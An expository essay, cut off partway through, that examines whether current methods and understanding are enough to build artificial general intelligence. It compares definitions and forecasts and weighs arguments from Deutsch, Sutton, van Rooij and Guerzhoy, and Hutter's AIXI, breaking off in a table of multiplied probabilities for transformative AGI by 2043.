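# Whether current tools and understanding are enough to build artificial general intelligence, and how to forecast its arrival

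## What it means to lack the tools or the understanding for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. "General" distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a chess program, which does only one thing well. The goal is old, but for a long time few people openly supported it. Ben Goertzel, who pursued it through the 1990s, when interest in AI was low, recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that anyone who talked about building thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". According to Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, many of the largest AI organisations now treat AGI as a target for the next decade (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026).

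People often disagree about when AGI will arrive because they disagree about what is missing. Some think the field needs more computers and more of the same work, while others think it needs a scientific idea that nobody has had yet. Two people who agree about what is missing can still give dates decades apart because they mean different things by AGI.

### How high the bar stands

AGI has two dimensions, breadth and level of ability, which people often confuse. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, points out in Musser's article that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs trained on text to produce text) were barely articulate but general. In 2023, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced that AGI was already here, judging by breadth alone. In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived or become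 imminent with its model GPT-6 Astra. Forecasters usually require a certain level of ability as well as breadth, but they differ on what that level is.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses one of the less demanding definitions of AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarises his definition of "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI, which he expects three to six years later, covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Under Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI, a system must pass a broad suite of ordinary cognitive tasks, and then teams of people with access to every detail of the system must search for months without finding a weak point. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, use "AGI" for roughly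 this minimal level, that of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, uses "AGI" for something closer to Legg's full AGI, a system with the brain's full cognitive range, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". (Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and the researchers checked and revised it.) Surveys of AI researchers tend to ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey used the same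 term for a much weaker standard, machines that could carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

Surveys also ask about full automation of labour, which refers to whole occupations, whereas HLMI refers to tasks. If machines did every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what work would be left for people in any occupation. Yet the researchers who answered a 2023 survey gave median dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. One explanation from Sarma and colleagues is that full automation also requires employers to put the machines to work. Elsewhere, they suggest that respondents react to how a question is framed. A gap of 69 years between such similar milestones suggests that framing accounts for much of the difference, which is a reason to distrust the precision of either date.

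The most exact definition comes from the panel of experts and practised forecasters behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It has a threshold for quality and one for cost:

- The system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
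- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

The system must also be on sale. An AI that matched the average office worker at everything might count as minimal AGI but would not meet this definition. An AI that beat nearly all lawyers, analysts and programmers but cost three times their wages and couldn't fix a pipe could meet it, though it would not count as HLMI.

So the definitions cannot be ranked from least to most demanding. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus as too strict in one respect, because it includes robotics, and too loose in another, because it requires neither long stretches of independent work nor new scientific insight. A system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues report a score instead of setting a single threshold.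 They divide human cognition into ten domains and adapt psychological tests to each. In 2025 they gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas.

Whichever definition of AGI a forecaster picks, the forecast also depends on what counts as its arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when widespread products use it, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so that lag may be a poor guide for AI.

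### What current methods consist of

Today's leading systems start from a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, engineers feed the network text from a large part of the internet and have it predict each next word. They compare each prediction with the word that actually follows, then adjust the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. Good predictions require grammar and a lot of knowledge about the world, which is why Agüera y Arcas thinks that mastering language makes everything else possible.

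Developers next train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program or a person can check, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Developers also let the model reason by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, so it uses more computing power on a hard question than on an easy one. Finally, they connect it to other software so that it can run code or search the web and use the results in its next step. A model that works through a long task this way is called an agent.

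A model's parameters usually stay fixed once training ends. The model can consult notes and earlier messages, but it does not learn lastingly from a week on the job as a new employee would. Researchers call this missing ability continual learning. In April 2026, Hassabis listed it among the problems still to solve, along with memory and consistent reasoning (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026).

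### Tools and understanding

A project can have the tools to build AGI without the understanding, and vice versa. "Tools" here covers everything needed to carry out an idea: computing power, data, algorithms, software and money. "Understanding" is a theory of what to build and why it would work.

| | Understanding present | Understanding lacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Tools present** | A suspension bridge today | The steam engine in 1712 |
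| **Tools lacking** | A Moon landing in 1961 | A cure for plague in 1348 |

When President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in 1961, physicists had known the laws of motion for nearly three centuries and the basic equation of rocket flight since 1903. NASA lacked the tools. It had no rocket large enough and no spacecraft for the trip, and building them took eight years of money and engineering. Thomas Newcomen had the opposite problem with his steam engine of 1712. Craftsmen could make the boiler and the cylinder, and he knew that steam leaves a vacuum when it condenses, but nobody had a theory of heat from which to calculate the most work a fire could yield. Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of one in 1824, when steam engines had been pumping out mines for over a century. A physician in 1348 lacked both understanding and tools, having neither germ theory nor antibiotics, while a bridge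 engineer today has the steel and can calculate the loads before construction.

Newcomen's case also shows that understanding has two parts. He knew what to build but did not fully know why it worked or how far it could be improved.

To help place AGI in one of these cells, we can ask whether we would know what program to write if we had unlimited computing power. If we would, we lack tools; otherwise we lack understanding, or at least the first part of it.

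Taken literally, the question has a surprising answer, because a formal definition of an ideally intelligent agent already exists. Legg and Marcus Hutter score an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simple ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment together with its rewards, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit of length halves an environment's weight. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI achieves the highest possible score, but it is incomputable, meaning that no computer can run it, however large or fast, and real programs can only approximate it. Genewein and colleagues, Hutter among them, concede a significant gap between this theory and present practice, and note that a more specialised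 method, such as a large neural network, may do better on a particular set of tests. The formula defines a target, but engineers cannot use it to determine which program comes close enough on affordable hardware.

The question is more useful when it specifies an amount of computing power. For example, would engineers know what to run if they had a thousand times today's computing power? Otherwise, it is unclear what counts as having the right algorithm. The essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* gives a 60% chance that all the fundamental algorithmic improvements AGI needs will be discovered in time. It then multiplies that by further factors, including the chance that the algorithms work in a realistic amount of time. A reader reasonably asked in a comment what the 60% was then the probability of. If an algorithm would work but takes a thousand years to run, either a faster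 computer or a better algorithm would solve the problem. Tools and understanding can therefore partly substitute for each other, and the line between them depends on how much computing power one assumes.

### Three claims about what is enough

Arguments about whether today's AI can "get there" often mix up three claims.

The boldest claim about current tools is that scaling alone will produce AGI, using the same basic method with more computing power, data and parameters. Recent progress is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it did not come from scaling alone. Developers scaled up pretraining, but they also added reinforcement learning, gave models time to reason and connected them to other software.

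A more moderate claim is that current methods are enough when combined with ordinary improvements, meaning the refinements that researchers find every year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by about a factor of three a year. They attribute this largely to many small changes, and less to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the 2017 network design that underlies today's language models. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* relies on this claim when it extrapolates trends to a "digital worker" able to do most virtual jobs by the early 2030s, because the past trend already includes years of refinements and the extrapolation assumes that they will continue.

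The third claim is that AGI needs a new basic idea. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people do after reading far less than the entire internet. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Bach's objection is about efficiency, but an inefficient learner might still do the work of a lawyer or an accountant as long as data and electricity don't run out. Goertzel's is about ability, and how much it matters depends on the definition of AGI, since Legg's full AGI requires a creative spark but minimal AGI perhaps does not.

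Someone can also list gaps in current systems without accepting the third claim. Hassabis names several things that these systems lack, but in October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years. Continual learning could need a deep new principle or a year of good engineering, and people may not know which until somebody has done it.

AGI could be close even if we do not yet know how to build it. A researcher who said in 2016 that language software needed a better network design would have been right, and the transformer appeared the next year. Knowing how to build something is no better a guide to when it will arrive, since 66 years passed between the rocket equation and the Moon landing.

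The fact that nobody knows how to build AGI is not enough to estimate when it will arrive. Suppose AGI requires one more idea, and the chance of finding it is the same each year. If that chance is 2%, there is a 50% probability of finding the idea within about 34 years. If it is 15%, the same probability is reached in a little over four years. In both cases, nobody knows how to build AGI until the idea is found. Forecasting a date therefore requires some estimate of the yearly chance, based on the number of people working on the problem, the promise of the approaches they are trying, or the record of comparable problems.

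### How to read a forecast

The public usually hears a forecast of AGI as a single year. That year is normally a median, the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving. A median of 2050 therefore means a 50% chance that AGI comes earlier, possibly much earlier.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The middle half of the probability spans 26 years, with 11 before 2050 and 15 after.

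Those dates are also conditional. The experts first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. They then gave dates on the assumption that this happens. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If one draws a straight line between the points for 2050 and 2065, the chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because they multiply the medians of two separate questions. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" omits the condition, which makes the date about seven years earlier. Other forecasts assume that no war or deliberate slowdown occurs, and they need the same care.

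The spread of a forecast can matter more than its median. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential or faster, small differences in the assumed rate lead to such different outcomes that a median may be of little use to a decision-maker. Comparing forecasts also requires a common target. FutureSearch plots several researchers' medians, with approximate intervals, under one overlapping definition: machines can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. This makes it more likely that differences between the forecasts reflect disagreement about AI rather than about wording.

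Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and whose median forecast for AGI at the time was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree mainly about how far rising benchmark scores indicate progress towards a machine that can do people's work. Two forecasters who disagree about this could both predict the same scores correctly, and neither would have a reason to change their date for AGI.

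## Whether AGI can be built without a theory of intelligence

Newcomen built a working steam engine without a theory of heat, and engineers might build AGI without a theory of intelligence. Some philosophers and scientists think this is impossible. If they are right, more money and computing power will not produce AGI until somebody explains what thinking is. Otherwise, engineers could search for a program that thinks and recognise it by what it does, and the theory could come later or never. Most of the arguments on both sides are about how large that search would be and what could make it smaller.

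### Deutsch's argument that explanation comes first

In his essay "Creative Blocks" (abridged version, Oxford Martin School, 2012), David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computation, argued that building AGI requires a theory of intelligence. He begins by arguing that AGI must be possible. The laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to imitate any physical object in as much detail as one likes, given enough time and memory. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do whatever a brain does. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post about the essay, argues more briefly that if a brain can think, it seems natural that a machine could too.

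Deutsch believed in 2012 that the field had made no progress in six decades, and he blames a false theory of knowledge. In his view, researchers wrongly assumed that a mind gets ideas by generalising from experience, which philosophers call induction. Deutsch follows Karl Popper, who held that people guess at explanations, criticise the guesses and keep the ones that survive. A comment in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* illustrates the difference with a person who has only ever seen years beginning with 19. They might generalise that all years do, but not if they could explain how the calendar works.

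Deutsch concludes that programmers cannot even guess what an AGI must do internally until they understand how people create explanations. The blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014) reproduces a passage from the full essay in which he compares trying to build an AGI without that understanding to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we make them tall enough.

The argument that AGI is possible is strong, and rejecting it requires something like Roger Penrose's view that the mind depends on unknown physics that no computer can simulate. But "enough time and memory" could mean any amount, so the argument gives no reason to think that the program would run on a machine we could afford.

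The argument is weaker when it moves from how minds work to what their builders must know. Deutsch (2019) maintains that all thinking consists of conjecture and criticism, and that every thinking entity must create explanations in fundamentally the same way. Even if this is true, it doesn't follow that the builders must know it. A training process could produce a program that conjectures and criticises while everyone involved believed in induction.

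Popper also doesn't explain which guesses to try first, which is what a programmer would most want to know. Infinitely many explanations fit any set of observations, so a program that tried them at random would almost never reach a good one. Another passage in the forum discussion suggests that a correct procedure would examine vast numbers of explanations and discard most of them very early. Its writer agrees with Deutsch that AGI will be distant as long as this kind of search is at an early stage.

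Deutsch agrees with the optimists that a single idea may be all that is missing. He reasons that because humans can create explanations and apes cannot, the information for doing so must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. But those differences depend on everything a chimpanzee's brain already does, and nobody knows how to build a chimpanzee's brain either. A short recipe can also be hard to find. A thief who tried a billion combinations a second could need 3,000 years to open a safe with a twenty-digit combination. In a talk summarised in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and Its Risks*, Deutsch called AGI inevitable but very hard, and saw no sign that it was imminent.

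It is hard to say what evidence would count against Deutsch's view, because he also said in that talk that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. Genewein and colleagues list several feats of AI systems in 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. A proof is not always an explanation, but nothing like this existed in 2012. Deutsch could reply with an argument he makes in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, in response to a test that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed for a future GPT-8. He argues that nobody can test for AGI the way they test software, because human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations. On this view, solving a problem that somebody else picked would not show that a machine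 thinks. That may be a good account of personhood, but it is a poor guide to when machines will do most intellectual work, since employees mostly work on problems that somebody else picked.

### Evolution as a builder without a theory

General intelligence can be produced without anyone understanding it, because evolution produced human intelligence that way. Genes varied, animals with useful variants left more offspring, and over hundreds of millions of years this led to brains that can do physics. Deutsch's remark about DNA supports the point, since nobody wrote the instructions he refers to.

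Evolution shows that a blind search can produce intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence about how much computation such a search needs. Evolution had a planet and an enormous amount of time, and attempts to convert that into computing power give very wide ranges. There is also a selection effect, because only an intelligent species can observe that evolution produced intelligence. Such a species would observe this even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion.

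Crows and octopuses are better evidence in this respect, because people could have existed without them. Both solve unfamiliar problems, and the octopus's line separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, when our common ancestor probably had a very simple nervous system. So some kind of flexible problem-solving evolved more than once, although as far as we know the ability to do science evolved only once.

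Engineers also have a better search method than evolution. Mutations occur regardless of whether they will help. Engineers training a neural network calculate which way to change each parameter to reduce the error, then adjust all the parameters together. This could make their search far more efficient than evolution's. But they need to supply something for the network to learn from, whereas evolution had the whole natural world to test organisms in.

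### "The Bitter Lesson" and the success of deep learning

AI researchers who think a theory is unnecessary usually point to the field's history. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton described how researchers repeatedly built their knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first and then stopped helping, and general methods that could use far more computing power overtook those programs. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) summarises the lesson as the view that computation, rather than hand-designed assumptions, has reliably driven progress.

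Sutton uses chess as one example. Many researchers tried to program the way grandmasters think about a position, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves. In speech recognition, statistical methods trained on recordings overtook programs based on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that keep improving with more computing power.

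Sutton's "bitter lesson" is evidence that AI can work without a theory of the subject matter. A team can build a superhuman chess program without understanding how grandmasters think, and perhaps a program that reasons without understanding how people reason. But the team still has to choose a method of search or learning, and the lesson doesn't settle whether today's method is good enough. Sutton doubts that it is. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn by imitating people when they should learn from their own experience.

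Computing power alone also achieves less than the slogan implies. Genewein and colleagues point out that simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead (five for each player) means considering 35¹⁰ sequences, almost three quadrillion. Strong programs avoid most of this work by estimating how good a position is and abandoning bad lines early.

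Learning has similar shortcuts. A convolutional network, a design for recognising images, applies the same small filter at every place in the picture, so it does not have to learn separately to recognise a cat in the left corner and a cat in the right corner. This is an example of an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some answers over others. Finding a good inductive bias takes some understanding, but a hunch that holds up in testing can be enough, without a theory of intelligence.

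Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, shows how far people can get without a theory of why their methods work. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on pictures with randomly assigned labels, so there was no pattern to learn. The networks memorised the labels almost perfectly. The same kinds of network, trained on the correct labels, recognised pictures they had never seen. The standard theory of the time could not explain why networks that could memorise every example learned anything general, and researchers still have only partial explanations.

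Working without a theory of intelligence has not prevented progress so far, but it makes progress harder to forecast. Performance often improves predictably with parameters, data and computing power, following approximate power laws that researchers found by fitting curves to results. Genewein and colleagues note that these laws sometimes break down. A developer with only a fitted curve cannot say in advance where it will stop applying, whereas a structural engineer who understands why steel bends can calculate the load at which an untested beam will fail.

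### The proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and her co-authors claim to have proved that nobody can find a program with human-like behaviour by learning from data in a realistic amount of time. They grant that such a program exists, because they accept that thinking is a form of computation (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*).

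They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do, free of any error. Each pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b*, both written as strings of bits, and *D* is the distribution from which the pairs come. Using any method, present or future, she must find a program *A* of limited length that satisfies

$$\Pr\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \;\ge\; \epsilon(n)$$

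The first term is the probability that the program's answer is human-like when the situation comes from *D*. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the subset that people might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation in bits. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The margin can be tiny but must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. If one of four possible behaviours is human-like, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. With situations of 100 bits and a margin of 1/*n*², Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 25.01% of the time, and she may fail to find it on most attempts.

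The proof links her task to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies bit strings labelled 0 or 1 and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to work out which. It sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue as follows:

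1. Suppose that a fast learning method solves Ingenia's task.
2. Give this method the labelled strings from Perfect-vs-Chance in place of human behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh strings. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But that problem is intractable, which in the paper means NP-hard, so a fast solution to it would also give fast solutions to a huge family of other hard problems. Most computer scientists believe no such fast solutions exist, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, the fast learning method cannot exist.

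Van Rooij and colleagues write that any AI built within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that systems that seem human-like are "decoys" that careful testing will expose. They extend these conclusions to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building a mind in pieces would not help, because a tractable way to build and assemble the pieces would be a tractable way to build the whole.

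The second step has a flaw. The method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it data from an arbitrary source, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on arbitrary strings, in which case the argument would not hold. Requiring the method to learn from any source would repair the logic, but the theorem would then show only that some patterns that look learnable are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

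Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection used to test image recognition. The replacement is valid because nothing in the mathematics refers to people. The same proof would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but neural networks have done it well since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell light pictures from dark ones.

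The proof does require that a computer can draw examples from the source efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction is far too weak, because it still allows labels produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can recover it from the output. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure (a chess player's moves obey the rules of chess, for example), and nobody has shown that the parts that matter contain anything as hard to learn as those labels.

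NP-hardness describes the worst cases of a problem as they grow, and particular cases can be much easier. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of points is NP-hard, yet in 2006 mathematicians reported a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points from a chip-design problem. A more relevant example is children, who learn a language in a few years from the speech of the people around them. Presumably they can do this because brains have the right inductive biases for language, and they would do no better than anyone else at learning the output of a hash function.

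To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) illustrates why the definition matters with a small theorem. For a finite set of tasks, the lowest average score that any weighting of the tasks can give an agent is its score on its worst task. An agent that scores 95% on nine tasks and 10% on a tenth averages 86.5% if the tasks count equally, but 10% if only the tenth counts. Any claim that a system has general intelligence, or that general intelligence is out of reach, must therefore specify which tasks a system will face and how often.

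Even a repaired proof might not apply to AGI as most forecasters define it, because Ingenia's program must do what people would do, whereas AGI must do the work at least as well as they would. A chess program that plays a winning move no human would consider fails Ingenia's requirement but meets the one for AGI. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable, which has been neither proved nor disproved.

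### Claims that neural networks are the wrong kind of system

Other critics object to neural networks in particular. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) argues that AGI cannot emerge from current networks at any scale. He calls them a "sophisticated sponge". In his view, they are static function approximators that lack the structure intelligence requires and cannot reorganise themselves.

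Part of Bui's case concerns the universal approximation theorem, which people sometimes cite in favour of neural networks. The theorem shows that a large enough network can match any continuous function, over a limited range of inputs, as closely as one likes. Bui is right that this proves little about intelligence. It guarantees that suitable parameter values exist, but not that training will find them or that the network will be small enough to build. However, a weak argument for neural networks is not evidence that they must fail.

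The objection that networks are static is stronger, since a trained model's parameters usually stay fixed. But a developer can connect a fixed network to a memory that it reads and writes, and the whole system can then change its behavior based on past events. A computer's processor is fixed in the same sense. Whether such memories are good enough has to be tested. Bui also concludes that networks lack "genuine understanding", partly on the basis of John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who follows written rules to produce fluent Chinese that he does not understand. If Searle is right, a machine could do all of a translator's work and still understand nothing. This matters to philosophers of mind, but it would not delay AGI as employers or forecasters define it.

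Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, has a different reason for thinking that scaling alone cannot be enough. He lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is symbol grounding, the requirement that a system's symbols connect to something beyond other symbols. He argues that the constraints belong to separate levels of description, none of which reduces to another, so progress at one level does not carry over to the rest.

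Bakshi's conclusion does not follow as directly as he suggests. Economics does not reduce to physics, since money can consist of coins, shells or database entries, yet a mint makes money by a purely physical process. Evolution likewise met all of Bakshi's constraints, to the extent that humans meet them, without a separate process for each. His thesis may still be correct about present systems, and he states five predictions with conditions that would refute them. The thesis is also narrower than it sounds, because it rules out reaching AGI through any single advance or through continued scaling alone, but not through a combination of improvements.

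### AIXI, a theory without the tools

If people can find intelligence by searching through programs, the ideal method would be to search through all of them and ignore the cost. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a precise description of an agent that does this. AIXI acts in turns. On each turn it takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*. On turn *k*, looking ahead to a final turn *m*, it chooses

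$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\left[r_k+\cdots+r_m\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

1. Treat every computer program *q* as a hypothesis about how the world works. *U* is a general-purpose computer that runs these programs. Keep only the programs that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards received so far.
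2. Give each surviving program a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so simple hypotheses count for more.
3. For every possible future, add up the rewards and multiply the total by the combined weight of the programs that predict that future.
4. Work backwards from the last turn, taking the best action whenever the agent has a choice (max) and a weighted sum over whatever the world might do in response (Σ). Then take the first action of the best plan, observe the result and start again.

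Suppose AIXI has one turn left and only two programs still fit its observations, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. Pressing the left button earns 1 point if the shorter program is correct, and pressing the right button earns 10 points if the longer one is correct. Otherwise, each earns nothing. The expected rewards are about 0.89 and 1.11 points, so AIXI presses the right button, even though it assigns a probability of 8/9 to earning nothing.

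If more turns remained, AIXI would also count the benefit of finding out which program is correct. It therefore explores when it expects doing so to increase its total reward, and stops once it is sure enough, without a separate rule for exploration. An agent that follows these steps gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

No computer can carry out these steps. Some programs run forever without producing the next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. Hutter's remedy is to limit the programs' length and running time, but this still takes too much computation to be practical. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, which is about the length of a dozen typed characters. A computer that tested a billion billion of them a second would need 40,000 years for a single turn, and each additional bit would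 double that time.

AIXI is therefore a theory without the tools to build it, the reverse of Newcomen's position. The missing tools include an algorithm practical enough to run, as well as faster hardware. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a design for an engine. They call the approximations built so far impractical and acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

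Critics also doubt that AIXI is a full theory of intelligence even in principle. AIXI considers only computable worlds but is not itself computable, so it cannot represent itself or another AIXI as part of its world. A robot following the theory would have no hypothesis in which dropping an anvil on its computer stops it from thinking. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed an extension in 2025 that addresses both problems, according to Genewein and colleagues.

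Another difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits, which eventually stops mattering, but that can take a very long time. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that one can choose a language in which the shortest program describes a world where any departure from a set routine is punished forever. AIXI would then never depart from the routine, and so would never learn that nothing bad happens. The definition of ideal intelligence thus depends on a choice of language that the theory does not settle.

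Deutsch would reject AIXI for a deeper reason. He says that treating an AGI as a machine that turns experiences and rewards into ideas is like trying to cure infections by balancing bodily humours. Yet AIXI is closer to Popper than this suggests. It considers every conjecture that a computer can express, eliminates those that experience refutes, and even assigns weights to the survivors. But it lacks an efficient way to arrive at good conjectures. Neither Popper nor Hutter explains how a physicist faced with a strange result can think of perhaps a dozen explanations and have one of them be right.

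Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining large neural networks may be a limited approximation of AIXI's way of predicting, because predicting text well requires finding the regularities that produced it. In their view, the approximation improves with scale, and adding planning would give an agent. They offer this as some support for the view that current methods can go far, but call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. The support is modest, because a method that approaches the ideal with unlimited data and computing power may still be far from it with any amount a company can buy.

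### Possibility, method and date

The two sides agree more than it appears about whether AGI is possible. Deutsch thinks it must be, and van Rooij and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that a human-like program exists. Evolution has already produced human intelligence, which is better evidence that AGI is possible than AIXI, a machine that nobody can build.

The disagreement is about method. Evolution produced intelligence without understanding it, so understanding is not always necessary, and "The Bitter Lesson" makes it plausible that engineers can manage without it too. Neither shows that the present kind of neural network will be enough. Bui and Bakshi could be right that it won't, but they would need to show empirically that such networks fail to acquire a particular ability. The intractability proof would settle the question of method if it applied to human behaviour, but no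 one has shown that it does.

Hardly any of these arguments give a date for AGI. Van Rooij and colleagues do offer a time span, the next few decades, but it depends on the faulty step in their proof. Deutsch gives no rate at which new ideas appear, so someone who accepted everything he wrote could still expect the missing one next year. Rejecting it all wouldn't rule out a search lasting a century either.

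## Arguments that AGI is decades or centuries away

Even if engineers can build AGI without a theory of intelligence, the wait could still be long, because the remaining work might be slow and expensive or companies might take decades to adopt what researchers produce. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, mentions that economists such as William Nordhaus think we might have more than 100 years left, but most of the detailed arguments are for a wait of decades. These arguments attribute the delay to different causes, so an event that weakens one may not affect the others.

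### Multiplying ten probabilities

In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, argued in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* that ten things must go right before AI can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. They call such a system transformative AGI. It must do physical work as well as office work, and there must be enough of it for the whole economy. They estimated a probability for each step and multiplied:

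| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry mass-produces cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
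| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

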